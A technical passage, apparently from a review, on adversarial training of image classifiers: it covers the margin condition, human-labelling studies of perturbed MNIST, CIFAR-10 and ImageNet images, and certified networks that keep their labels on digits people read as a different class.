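Network training takes small steps instead of refitting the whole classifier each time, so it may not oscillate in this way. But the result shows that the adversarial training procedure can produce a poor classifier even when its objective has a good minimum.

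### Why ordinary training is not enough

Ordinary training, without an adversary, is enough under the corrected definition of adversarial risk if there is only one Bayes classifier and training finds it exactly. Suggala and colleagues' Theorems 5 to 7 cover what can happen otherwise.

Theorem 6 concerns a classifier that is only nearly optimal. The data come from two equally frequent Gaussian classes with means ±w* and variance 1 in every direction. Only k of the d coordinates of w* are nonzero, so the other d − k contain only noise. The Bayes classifier is the sign of w*·x. The nearly optimal classifier replaces w* with w, which equals w* on the k relevant coordinates and ±1/√(d − k) on the rest. These extra weights are tiny, with a combined Euclidean length of 1.

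If ‖w*‖² = 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83, the Bayes error is Φ(−2.20) = 1.4%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a positive input, the score w·x has a mean of 4.83 and a standard deviation of √5.83 = 2.41. Zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so w has an error of 2.3%, less than one percentage point above the Bayes error.

Suppose the adversary changes only the irrelevant coordinates, moving each by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The Bayes classifier does not use these coordinates, so the true label stays the same. The score of w falls by ε√(d − k), which equals 9.66 when ε = 9.66/√(d − k). Every score between 0 and 9.66, the range within two standard deviations of the mean, becomes negative, so the attack fools w on 95% of inputs. With 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, ε is less than 0.1, a tenth of each coordinate's standard deviation.

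Theorem 5 considers a classifier that uses only half of the useful coordinates. This classifier has a clean error of 16%, compared with 8% for the Bayes classifier. An adversary can lower the half it uses and raise the other half by the same amount, which leaves the Bayes label unchanged. Suggala and colleagues state that this attack fools the restricted classifier on more than 95% of inputs. That figure is too high, because the corrected definition counts only inputs on which the two classifiers agree before the attack, about 87% here. The attack succeeds on nearly all of those.

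Theorem 7 covers data that have several Bayes classifiers because some coordinates are always zero. Gradient descent leaves the weights on those coordinates at their random starting values. The trained classifier can match the Bayes error and still misclassify 95% of inputs under attack.

The same can happen when the margin condition holds exactly. Suppose the two squares of noisy data have 10,000 extra coordinates that are always zero, and a classifier gives each a leftover weight of 0.01 and the horizontal coordinate a weight of 1. The classifier still has the lowest possible standard risk, 0.3. But an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can shift its score by more than 3, enough to flip its answer on every input, even though the margin condition holds for budgets up to 1. Adversarial training would remove the leftover weights, or at least make them harmless, without reducing clean accuracy.

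### Telling a failed margin from the other causes

Each explanation implies a different response when one changes the training but keeps the data source, the norm and the budget fixed.

| Cause of the lost accuracy | Change that should reduce the loss |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | More training images, labelled or not |
| Classifier too simple | A richer network, which should also fit the training images better under attack |
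| Separated data that need an enormous network | Only an impractically large network |
| Training that does not converge | A better optimizer for the same objective |
| Failed margin condition | None, once the loss reaches the minimum that the data impose |

On CIFAR-10, networks from 2020 fitted the training images well under attack but failed on new ones. This suggests a shortage of data more than networks too simple to fit the training set. The good fit does not show that the margin condition holds, because the images lie far enough apart for a flexible network to fit them robustly even with random labels.

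If more data, larger networks and better optimizers stopped reducing the loss, the cause could still be either a failed margin condition or the need for an enormous network. More photographs could help to decide between them, because pairs from different classes less than 16/255 apart would show that the data margin is smaller than the current sample suggests. Testing the human margin would require showing people the perturbed images that the network gets wrong. If they still give the original label, the network's answer is wrong, but if they choose another class, the training objective rewarded the wrong answer.

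## Perturbed images shown to human viewers

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed people perturbed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and asked what they saw. Suggala and colleagues based their answer to whether image datasets satisfy the margin condition on these results.

### Small images under three norms

Sharif and colleagues ran a separate study for each norm, with 399 participants in all. (Their abstract gives 299, but the groups add up to 399.) Each participant sorted 25 images into the dataset's ten classes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered test images, another saw images altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images altered to fool both. The networks were robust ones trained by Mądry and colleagues.

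The L0 study used 75 MNIST digits. An automatic attack changed 4.9% of a digit's pixels on average. A team member then edited the same digits by hand in a photo editor to fool people as well as the network, checking the network's output and changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784.

The other two studies each used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and automatic attacks for both kinds of altered image. In the L2 study, every altered image was at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from its original. The attack started from an image at that distance with either high or low structural similarity to the original. Structural similarity is a score designed to follow human judgments of image quality, so a high score was meant to avoid misleading human viewers and a low one to mislead them. In the L∞ study, the L∞ distance was 0.1, and the attack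 raised or lowered the same score after each step.

The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Norm, dataset and distance | Unaltered images | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST, 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The hand-edited digits clearly changed class, since by majority vote none of the 75 kept its original label. People who saw them scored 3% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so they must have perceived different digits. They were also nearly as confident as the people who saw unaltered digits (4.19 against 4.47).

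The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret, because confidence fell to about 3 in both studies. Some photographs may have become unrecognizable without coming to look like another class. If people recognized 29% of the L∞ images and guessed at random on the rest, their accuracy would also be 36%. Tramèr and colleagues do not count an unrecognizable image as a change of class, so by their definition these averages do not prove that any photograph changed class.

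### Why the ordinary attacks matter

The images altered to fool only the network show that the size of a change does not determine its effect on people. The automatic L0 attack changed slightly more pixels than the manual edits, yet people read its digits as well as unaltered ones. In the L2 study, both kinds of altered image were equally far from the originals, but people's accuracy fell by 4 points for one kind (not statistically significant) and by 36 points for the other.

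The L∞ attack significantly lowered people's accuracy, by 12 points, even when it was meant not to mislead them, compared with 55 points for the images meant to mislead them. Sharif and colleagues had adjusted their attack to keep the photographs looking like the originals, so an unadjusted attack might have lowered accuracy more at these distances.

Whether the margin condition is violated therefore depends on all the images within the budget, and most attacks may never reveal a violation. Someone who tested only the automatic L0 attack would have concluded that changing 5% of a digit's pixels is harmless.

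### What Suggala and colleagues concluded

Suggala and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 does not satisfy the margin condition for L∞ perturbations of about 0.1, which they described as larger than is typical in practice. They left open whether benchmark datasets satisfy it for perturbations of the usual size. Tramèr and colleagues later tested MNIST digits at perturbation sizes for which some networks have proven robustness guarantees.

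They also wrote that adversarial training with such large perturbations will produce models with low standard accuracy. This does not follow from the human studies. Theorem 4 applies only if no Bayes classifier satisfies the condition, and human judgment is only one way to label the space between the photographs. The data margin of the CIFAR-10 sample is 0.106, just above 0.1, so some classifier gives every sampled image its original label under all perturbations up to 0.1.

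If the same separation held for all CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training at this budget would not have to reduce clean accuracy. But for any photograph with a human margin below 0.1, adversarial training would reward errors that clean accuracy does not measure, as in the invented example of the ones and sevens.

### Biased guesses about larger photographs

CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so people see little detail in them. Experiments with larger photographs began with Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people ImageNet photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. The participants then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

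The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32/255 and pushed ten networks towards the wrong class of the pair. To make the perturbations more likely to affect people, Elsayed and colleagues gave each network an extra layer that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps the perturbation's size but removes nearly all its effect on networks.

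Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed photographs than on the clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same design and number of participants. They estimate that the perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

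In another test, the correct answer was not among the options. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. With perturbations of 40/255, they chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time. These choices were biased guesses between two wrong answers, and a few dog-like textures can cause such a bias even if nobody sees a dog.

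A perturbation changes an image's true class only if people choose a different class when they have enough time and the original class is among their options. Elsayed and colleagues argue that their perturbations generally fooled viewers without changing the true class, because viewers with no time limit still see the original class. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for photographs of cats and dogs, people misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed photographs and 8.9% of the controls. Most answers were still correct, and the extra errors may have occurred only because the perturbation hid useful parts of some photographs.

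Whether images satisfy the margin condition therefore depends on how long the human labeller may look. A photograph that people call a snake after 63 milliseconds and a spider after five seconds violates the condition only if the quick answer counts as the true label. For most purposes the slower answer is the better label, since people given only a glimpse also make mistakes on clean photographs.

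Images close to the human boundary may be exceptions. Elsayed and colleagues show one photograph of a cat that already looks rather like a dog. A perturbation of 8/255 strengthens the resemblance, and larger perturbations have an effect that is visible even when people look for a long time. They did not use this photograph in the experiment, but even a small share of such cases would violate the margin condition.

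### Small shifts at benchmark budgets

In their other experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and set no time limit. This range includes 4/255, the L∞ budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph with different perturbations and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

In one version, with 389 participants, each copy was pushed towards a different wrong class. A participant might be asked which of two copies of an omelette image looked more like a cat. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the copy that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2/255, people chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images chose it 85% of the time. People's answers also depended on which of the two classes the question named, so they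 were not just picking the less distorted copy.

This experiment can detect very small effects because the original class does not help people choose between the copies. For the same reason, it cannot show that the class has changed. When people had to name what was in a single photograph, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

Limited answer options can also make people seem to agree with networks more than they do. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) re-examined earlier reports that people can guess which label a network gives to an adversarial image. They attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and answer options, among other factors, agreement fell to near chance.

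People may also disagree about an image's class even when they can choose from all the classes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated images of digits that lie near a network's boundary between two classes, or that two networks classify differently. They showed nearly 20,000 of these to 246 people, who could answer with any digit from 0 to 9. Viewers' answers were clearly divided on more than half of the images. If viewers split evenly between 3 and 5, a tiny change to the image can reverse the majority, so such images lie on the human boundary between the two classes. Wei and colleagues did not make the images by perturbing dataset images within a budget, so the results do not show how close this boundary is to real data.

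### Photographs altered with robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives the strongest evidence that perturbations can change the category people see in larger photographs. The researchers found the perturbations by attacking adversarially trained networks. Many of the small changes that fool an ordinary network don't fool these, so an attack has to alter features that people may also rely on.

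The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels. Each appeared for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern afterwards, and viewers then chose among nine classes, including the photograph's original class. The 119 participants saw perturbations with L2 budgets of up to 50. Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on budgets up to 30, where human perception seemed to be robust. In the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, they report that random noise of size 30 barely changed the human error rate, which was 13.4% compared with 11.6% on clean photographs.

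Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but perturbations of the same size from a robust network often changed their answers. When these perturbations were designed only to move the network away from the original class, about 90% of human answers no longer named that class. When they were designed to move it toward a particular new class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target class, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not make people noticeably more likely to choose that class.

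The margin condition concerns individual photographs, but these figures are averages over many. If only 10% of answers name the original class, at most 20% of the photographs can have half or more of their viewers naming it, so for at least 80% of the photographs most viewers would choose another class. That 80% might include unrecognizable images, since viewers had to pick one of the nine classes.

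The targeted result is better evidence of a real change of class. An average of 60% is possible only if most viewers choose the target in at least a fifth of the cases. Each photograph had eight possible targets, so at least a fifth of the photographs had a target that most viewers would choose. These are estimates for the pooled viewers, because some images had only two viewers. If they are even roughly right, the human margin condition fails at an L2 budget of 30 for a substantial share of photographs.

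Short viewing times do not seem to explain the effect. In a follow-up at a perturbation budget of 20, the share of answers that differed from the original class was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Even 800 milliseconds is less than a person would normally take over a difficult image, but it is far longer than Elsayed and colleagues allowed.

Gaziv and colleagues also perturbed photographs from outside ImageNet, taken from the internet and social media, and people chose the target class 55% of the time. With the most effective network, people began choosing the target class more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, well below 30.

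*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used the same method in reverse, strengthening the features of the correct class. With L2 budgets of 10 and 20, people became more accurate at recognizing 16 kinds of animal. Standard image-enhancement methods made larger changes, averaging between 26 and 106, without improving accuracy. An L2 change of 20 can therefore make a photograph easier or harder to classify correctly, depending on its direction. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) shows macaques images with model-guided changes, but it measures neural activity, not the labels that the margin condition requires.

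### Robust networks as imperfect guides

A search that uses a robust network can miss perturbations that would change people's answers, because it relies on the network's own classifications. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a comparable robust network. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat the rates at which people's answers changed as lower bounds, since a network that matched human vision more closely might find smaller perturbations that change people's answers.

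*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) measures how far robust networks still are from human judgment. The study took four ImageNet classifiers trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

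The four classifiers each agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make two of them disagree. Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with each human answer, so the average over all four has to be about 50%, and only the differences between classifiers are informative. None did clearly better than the others, although a classifier that judged as people do would have scored about 86%.

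A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants measurably more often.

These pictures could be any distance from a real photograph, so they do not test the margin condition. They do show that robustness within 4/255 leaves a network's decision boundaries at larger distances largely undetermined. The search for perturbations that change what people see relies on those boundaries, so it can fail even when the human margin is smaller than the budget.

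### Comparison with the usual budgets

Most of the experiments in which perturbed images strongly affected people used perturbation budgets well above those in robustness tests. For L2 on ImageNet, the table uses a budget of 3, which is common in training.

| Experiment | Budget | Usual budget | Ratio | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 in L2 | 0.5 | 12 | Accuracy fell from 93% to 57% |
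| Sharif and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 in L∞ | 8/255 | 3.2 | Accuracy fell from 91% to 36% |
| Elsayed and colleagues, ImageNet | 32/255 in L∞ | 4/255 | 8 | More errors after a brief glimpse |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired photographs | 2/255 to 16/255 in L∞ | 4/255 | 0.5 to 4 | Slight bias between two copies |
| Gaziv and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 30 in L2 | 3 | 10 | Target class chosen 60% of the time |

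L2 budgets for images of different sizes are not directly comparable. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly, an L2 change of 30 alters each value in the photograph by about 20/255, while a change of 6 alters each value in the CIFAR-10 image by about 28/255. So Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers with a smaller average change per value than Sharif and colleagues used.

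Changing every value of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255, the most the L∞ benchmark allows, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of only 6.1. Viewers began to choose the target class at an L2 length of about 9, which no perturbation within that limit can reach. A perturbation of length 30 must change at least one value by about 20/255, far more than the benchmark allows.

In the table, only the paired comparisons included the ImageNet benchmark budget, and they found a bias but no change of class. The evidence at benchmark budgets is less reassuring for smaller images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes informal cases on CIFAR-100 in which attacks within 8/255 also changed what people saw, and a relabelling study has since tested that budget on CIFAR-10.

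## Handwritten digits that change class inside a certified radius

Most of the perturbations that changed people's answers about photographs were far larger than the changes that networks learn to resist. On MNIST, researchers have trained networks that keep their answers on most digits when every pixel can change by 0.3 or even 0.4, and have proved this for some of them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose MNIST. They altered digits within those limits, asked people to label them, and compared the labels with the networks' answers.

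### Making the images

They started with 100 random test digits and used a different program for each norm. Neither program relied on the networks being tested, so the same images could be used to test all of them.

For the L0 norm, the program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training digits of every other class, then picked the version closest to the test digit in L0. It grouped the pixels that differed strongly between the two images into patches and tried every combination. If the test digit was an 8 and the closest match was a 3, one patch might erase the left side of the 8, which is enough to make a 3, while another might only move its outline. An image generator trained on digits was then used to score how plausible each candidate was as a member of its new class. This selection halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images had an average of 25.9 changed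 pixels, about 3% of the image.

For the L∞ norm, the program moved each pixel of the test digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4 towards a matched digit of another class. It used only target classes that had given convincing results, so a 1 could become a 7 or a 4 but no other digit.

One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

A budget of 0.4 is enough to redraw a digit. Black background has the value 0 and white ink the value 1, so an editor can turn a 3 into an unevenly inked 8 by adding strokes of brightness 0.4 and dimming the old ink to 0.6. With a budget of 0.3, the new strokes have brightness at most 0.3 and the old ones at least 0.7, so the 3 still stands out. This may be why the handmade images succeeded much more often at 0.4.

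### How forty people read them

Each of 40 people labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new class. All viewers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Perturbation | Automated images that changed class | Handmade images that changed class |
|---|---|---|
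| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Some of these figures probably rest on a looser rule than 70% agreement. For the L0 images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 successes, 34 digits that kept their class and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107, although there were only 100 images. An earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives 48 successes in its text, which makes the total 100, but 55% in its table. For L∞ changes of 0.3, the text gives 14 successes and the table 21%. The higher figures may count every image whose most common answer was a new class. If so, the rates with 70% agreement would be 48% and 14%.

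The average image also had fewer than six viewers, because forty people who each label 50 altered digits give only 2,000 answers, spread over at least 350 images.

Even so, the results at 0.4 leave little doubt that the human margin condition fails there. The success rates are lower bounds, since a better editor might succeed where an attempt failed. The researcher's edits changed the class of 44 of 50 random digits, so even allowing for the small sample, at least about three quarters of MNIST digits have a human margin of 0.4 or less. At 0.3 the same calculation gives at least about 15%, so the human condition fails there too, although the data margin of the MNIST sample is 0.37. MNIST therefore has the same mismatch as the invented example of the ones and sevens.

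### What the certificate proves

The most striking test was of a network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). An attack that fails to fool a network may have missed the right perturbation, so Zhang and colleagues compute what the network could output for any image within the budget.

The calculation starts with a range for each pixel and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b, where pixel a is white and pixel b is black. With a budget of 0.4, a lies between 0.6 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.4, so the unit's output lies between 0.8 and 2. The output ranges of one layer are the input ranges of the next. At the end, the calculation gives a lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score. If all these bounds are positive,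 no allowed perturbation can change the network's answer.

The ranges are wider than necessary because they combine extreme values that may never occur together for any single image. The method can therefore fail to certify a digit on which the network is robust, but every certificate it issues is correct. At a budget of 0.4, Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of test digits without a certificate to 12.06%, and their network misclassified 2.17% of unaltered digits.

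Tramèr and colleagues ran one of these networks, certified on 87% of test digits, on their images at 0.4. It gave the original label to 96 of the 100 automated images, as expected from the certificate. But its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

(The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%. The higher figure, from the results section, fits the other numbers better. People assigned a new class to 37 of the automated images, so a network that always repeated the original label would agree with them on the remaining 63. By the same reasoning it would agree on 12% of the handmade images.)

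The proof correctly guarantees that the network gives a certified digit's test label to every image within 0.4 of it, whatever the image looks like. If an image within 0.4 of a certified 3 looks like an 8 to human readers, the network will still label it a 3. If the 50 handmade images are typical, 88% of test digits can change class within 0.4. Since 87% have a certificate, at least 75% must be in both groups, and for those digits the certificate implies that the network mislabels some image within the certified radius.

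These mistakes count against robustness only under the exact-in-the-ball definition, which uses the altered image's own label. By that definition, the certified network has an adversarial risk of at least 75% at a budget of 0.4. Under the standard objective, the same mistakes count as successes. The corrected definition of Suggala and colleagues excludes them, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also excludes them from its definition of an adversarial perturbation.

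A smaller target radius does not necessarily keep the certified region within the human margin. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) examined two kinds of certified network and found that the certified radius well exceeded the target for a considerable share of test images.

### Networks trained at different budgets

Tramèr and colleagues also compared several published networks on the images that had changed class. The table shows how often each network agreed with people, alongside its robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. ABS classifies a digit by how well a model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary ABS first rounds the pixels to black or white.

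| Network | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.4 | Agreement with people, L∞ 0.4 | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels in L0 | Agreement with people, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 51% | 0% | 80% |
| L0 defence | 0% | 27% | 45% | 38% |
| ABS | 0% | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Binary ABS | 60% | 8% | 63% | 47% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ 0.3 | 7% | 16% | 0% | 56% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 2 | 0% | 19% | 40% | 27% |

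Binary ABS is the most robust network at 0.4 and agrees with people least often there, because rounding the pixels erases the faint strokes of a new digit along with harmless perturbations. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images that people read as a 1 and a 4 but that become identical once every pixel is rounded at 0.5.

The rest of the table fits the pattern less well. ABS has no robust accuracy at 0.4, yet it agrees with people far less often than the undefended network. The percentages also come from only 37 images for L∞ and 55 for L0. The undefended network may have been a favourable choice too. It agreed with people on 80% of the L0 images and 33% of the L∞ images at 0.3, while the undefended network in the earlier workshop paper agreed on 54% and none. Two of the robust networks agreed with people on slightly more than 54% of the L0 images.

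In a better comparison, Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks with the same architecture, varying only the L∞ training budget from 0 to 0.4. As the budget grew, the networks matched human labels on the class-changing images less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 matched them less often than the undefended network did.

A failed margin condition can explain this harm only at training budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. At those budgets, the training objective assigns the original label to images that people place in a new class, so it directly rewards the network's mistakes. Training at 0.1 assigns labels only within 0.1 of the data, while every L∞ image in the test used its whole budget of 0.3 or 0.4, and nothing in these experiments suggests that digits change class within 0.1. The theorem of Suggala and colleagues does not rule out the harm. It concerns the network's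 answers on the data, and a minimizer must also keep those answers within the training budget, but a network trained at 0.1 may give any label at a distance of 0.3 from the data.

The harm at small budgets must therefore come from the way networks extrapolate. Their robustness did not extend to perturbations of 0.3, against which networks trained at 0.1 and 0.2 had robust accuracies of 0% and 6%. They cannot have learned to round every pixel, or they would have done much better. They may have learned to discount faint strokes. They would then miss a new stroke of brightness 0.3, but a well-chosen pattern of the same size could still fool them.

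A classifier can ignore relevant changes even without adversarial training. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier computes the radius from only 490 coordinates and is almost always right on random test points. An attacker can enlarge the ten ignored coordinates of a typical point on the inner sphere until the point reaches the outer sphere, an L2 change of about 0.7. The classifier's answer stays the same because it doesn't use those ten coordinates.

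Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for similar blind spots on ImageNet. Their algorithm starts from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moves towards a photograph of another, such as a dog, in small steps that leave the network's confidence nearly unchanged. The final image looks almost exactly like a dog, but the network still classifies it as a goose. They found such images for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. To measure how far the blind spots extended between these images, they mixed each original photograph with pairs of its blind-spot images. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave these mixtures an average confidence of 0.56 in the original class, while one adversarially trained at 4/255 gave them 0.83. For a second architecture, DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the figure from 0.68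 to 0.59, although that network was also less confident about the original photographs. Excessive invariance far beyond the training budget therefore occurs on ImageNet as well as MNIST, but adversarial training does not always increase it.

### Why test accuracy stays high

The certified network classifies 98% of ordinary test digits correctly but misclassifies many altered digits that people can read. As in the invented example of the ones and sevens, these mistakes are on digits missing from the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of such digits might contain none of the altered images.

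This explains how a network can fit the training digits. By the midpoint argument, this requires only that digits of different classes lie more than 2ε apart, and nearly all MNIST digits do at ε = 0.4. The argument does not explain why the network is also robust on *new* digits. That requires a property that predicts the class in MNIST, changes little under large perturbations, and still differs from what people use to recognize digits. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 1/2. In MNIST this number is fairly predictive of an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel hardly affects it because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. It should predict little in handwriting generally, since anyone can write an 8 with a thin pen.

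They make the idea precise with a model in which each input has a hidden class z, equal to +1 or −1. The feature x₁ is z/2, and people label inputs by its sign, so no L∞ perturbation below 1/2 can change their label. A second feature, x₂, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. There are also many weak Gaussian features. In the real world k is large, say 100, so x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. Preparing a dataset removes unusual inputs, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time. A small share of the dataset's labels, say 1%, are also wrong.

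A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ gives the same answer under any perturbation smaller than 1, so its accuracy on the dataset is 94.5% with or without an attack of size 0.99. (The paper's bound of 1 − α/2, or 95%, does not account for the wrong labels.) But the same attack can reverse the sign of x₁, which also reverses the label people give. For every input, the attacker can find a perturbation for which the classifier and people disagree.

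As Tramèr and colleagues define the model, the other features carry no further information about the label once x₁ is known. The Bayes classifier is therefore the sign of x₁, and it withstands every perturbation below 1/2. The paper incorrectly states that this classifier is vulnerable to tiny perturbations of the weak features, but the result about x₂ doesn't depend on that claim.

In the model, too much robustness still lowers accuracy, because the sign of x₁ is right on 99% of the dataset and the sign of x₂ on only 94.5%. This loss disappears if the preparation removes every input on which the two features disagree. The data margin then rises from 1/2 to 1, and the sign of x₂ becomes a Bayes classifier that satisfies the margin condition for every budget below 1. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 0.99 would then keep the full 99% accuracy, as the theorem guarantees, while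 the human margin would still be 1/2. MNIST seems close to this extreme.

Other datasets may have fewer empty gaps between classes. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN to make counterfactuals, which are training images turned into another class by a small L2 change. Robust networks often kept the old label, as on MNIST. But they were also less confident on unaltered training images that had a counterfactual close by, and misclassified more of them. On SVHN, training collapsed at budgets of 0.5 and above. Many SVHN counterfactuals were about 1 from their originals, the distance at which two classes start to conflict at a budget of 0.5. These results are less certain than those on MNIST, because Yeats and colleagues checked the new classes with ordinary networks, not people,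 and their method sometimes failed on SVHN.

If gaps in the data make excessive robustness possible, filling those gaps should reduce it. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by letting the adversary rotate and shift each digit slightly before changing its pixels. Robustness at large perturbation budgets became harder to learn, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often on the class-changing images. Networks trained at large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

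### Building a distance that matches human judgment

Replacing the L∞ norm with a distance that follows human perception might avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance of this kind would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with people if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of a different class. Given such a distance and one labelled example per class, every new digit can be classified correctly by assigning it the class of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, defined as 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

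The proof is sound, but its strict definition of alignment requires a 3 to be closer to the strangest 3 anyone could write than to an 8 that differs by a single stroke. People probably do not judge similarity that way. The margin condition requires much less, and a small enough L∞ budget may satisfy it. The argument rules out an easily built distance with a radius that contains every harmless change and no harmful one.

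A more practical weakness of distances learned from data is that small changes to an image can distort them, as Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used distances computed by CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to choose which of two images is more like a third. One version agreed with people 85.1% of the time, but agreement fell to 0% when an attacker could change the third image by 4/255 in L∞. Adversarial fine-tuning raised agreement to 91.1% on unaltered images and 71.8% under attack. At this small budget, adversarial training brought the network closer to human judgment, the opposite of its effect on the MNIST images. But replacing the L∞ norm with such a distance still requires first choosing an L∞ budget to make the distance itself robust.

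### Training on relabelled images

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to correct the mistakes by training on images that change class. They generated these images with Tramèr and colleagues' program, had ten people label 500 of them, and tested on 100 of the handmade images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people on handmade images |
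|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then relabelled images | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and relabelled images together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues instead gave each altered image the label of its original digit, agreement with people fell below 30% for both starting networks. Training on the relabelled images after adversarial training undid much of the robustness. Training on adversarial and relabelled images together worked best, but the resulting network was less robust than the purely adversarial one and agreed with people less often than the ordinary one. Training was also unstable. The network reached 87% and 76% on the two tests at one point, but using test results to choose when to stop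 training overstates a method's performance.

More relabelled images might help, but at a budget of 0.3 the two goals contradict each other on every digit that can change class within that budget. Large photographs could also require too many relabelled images. Balasubramanian and colleagues found blind spots leading from a photograph towards apparently any image of any other class, and they expect that adding examples for particular pairs of classes would not remove them.

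## CIFAR-10 at the benchmark budget of 8/255

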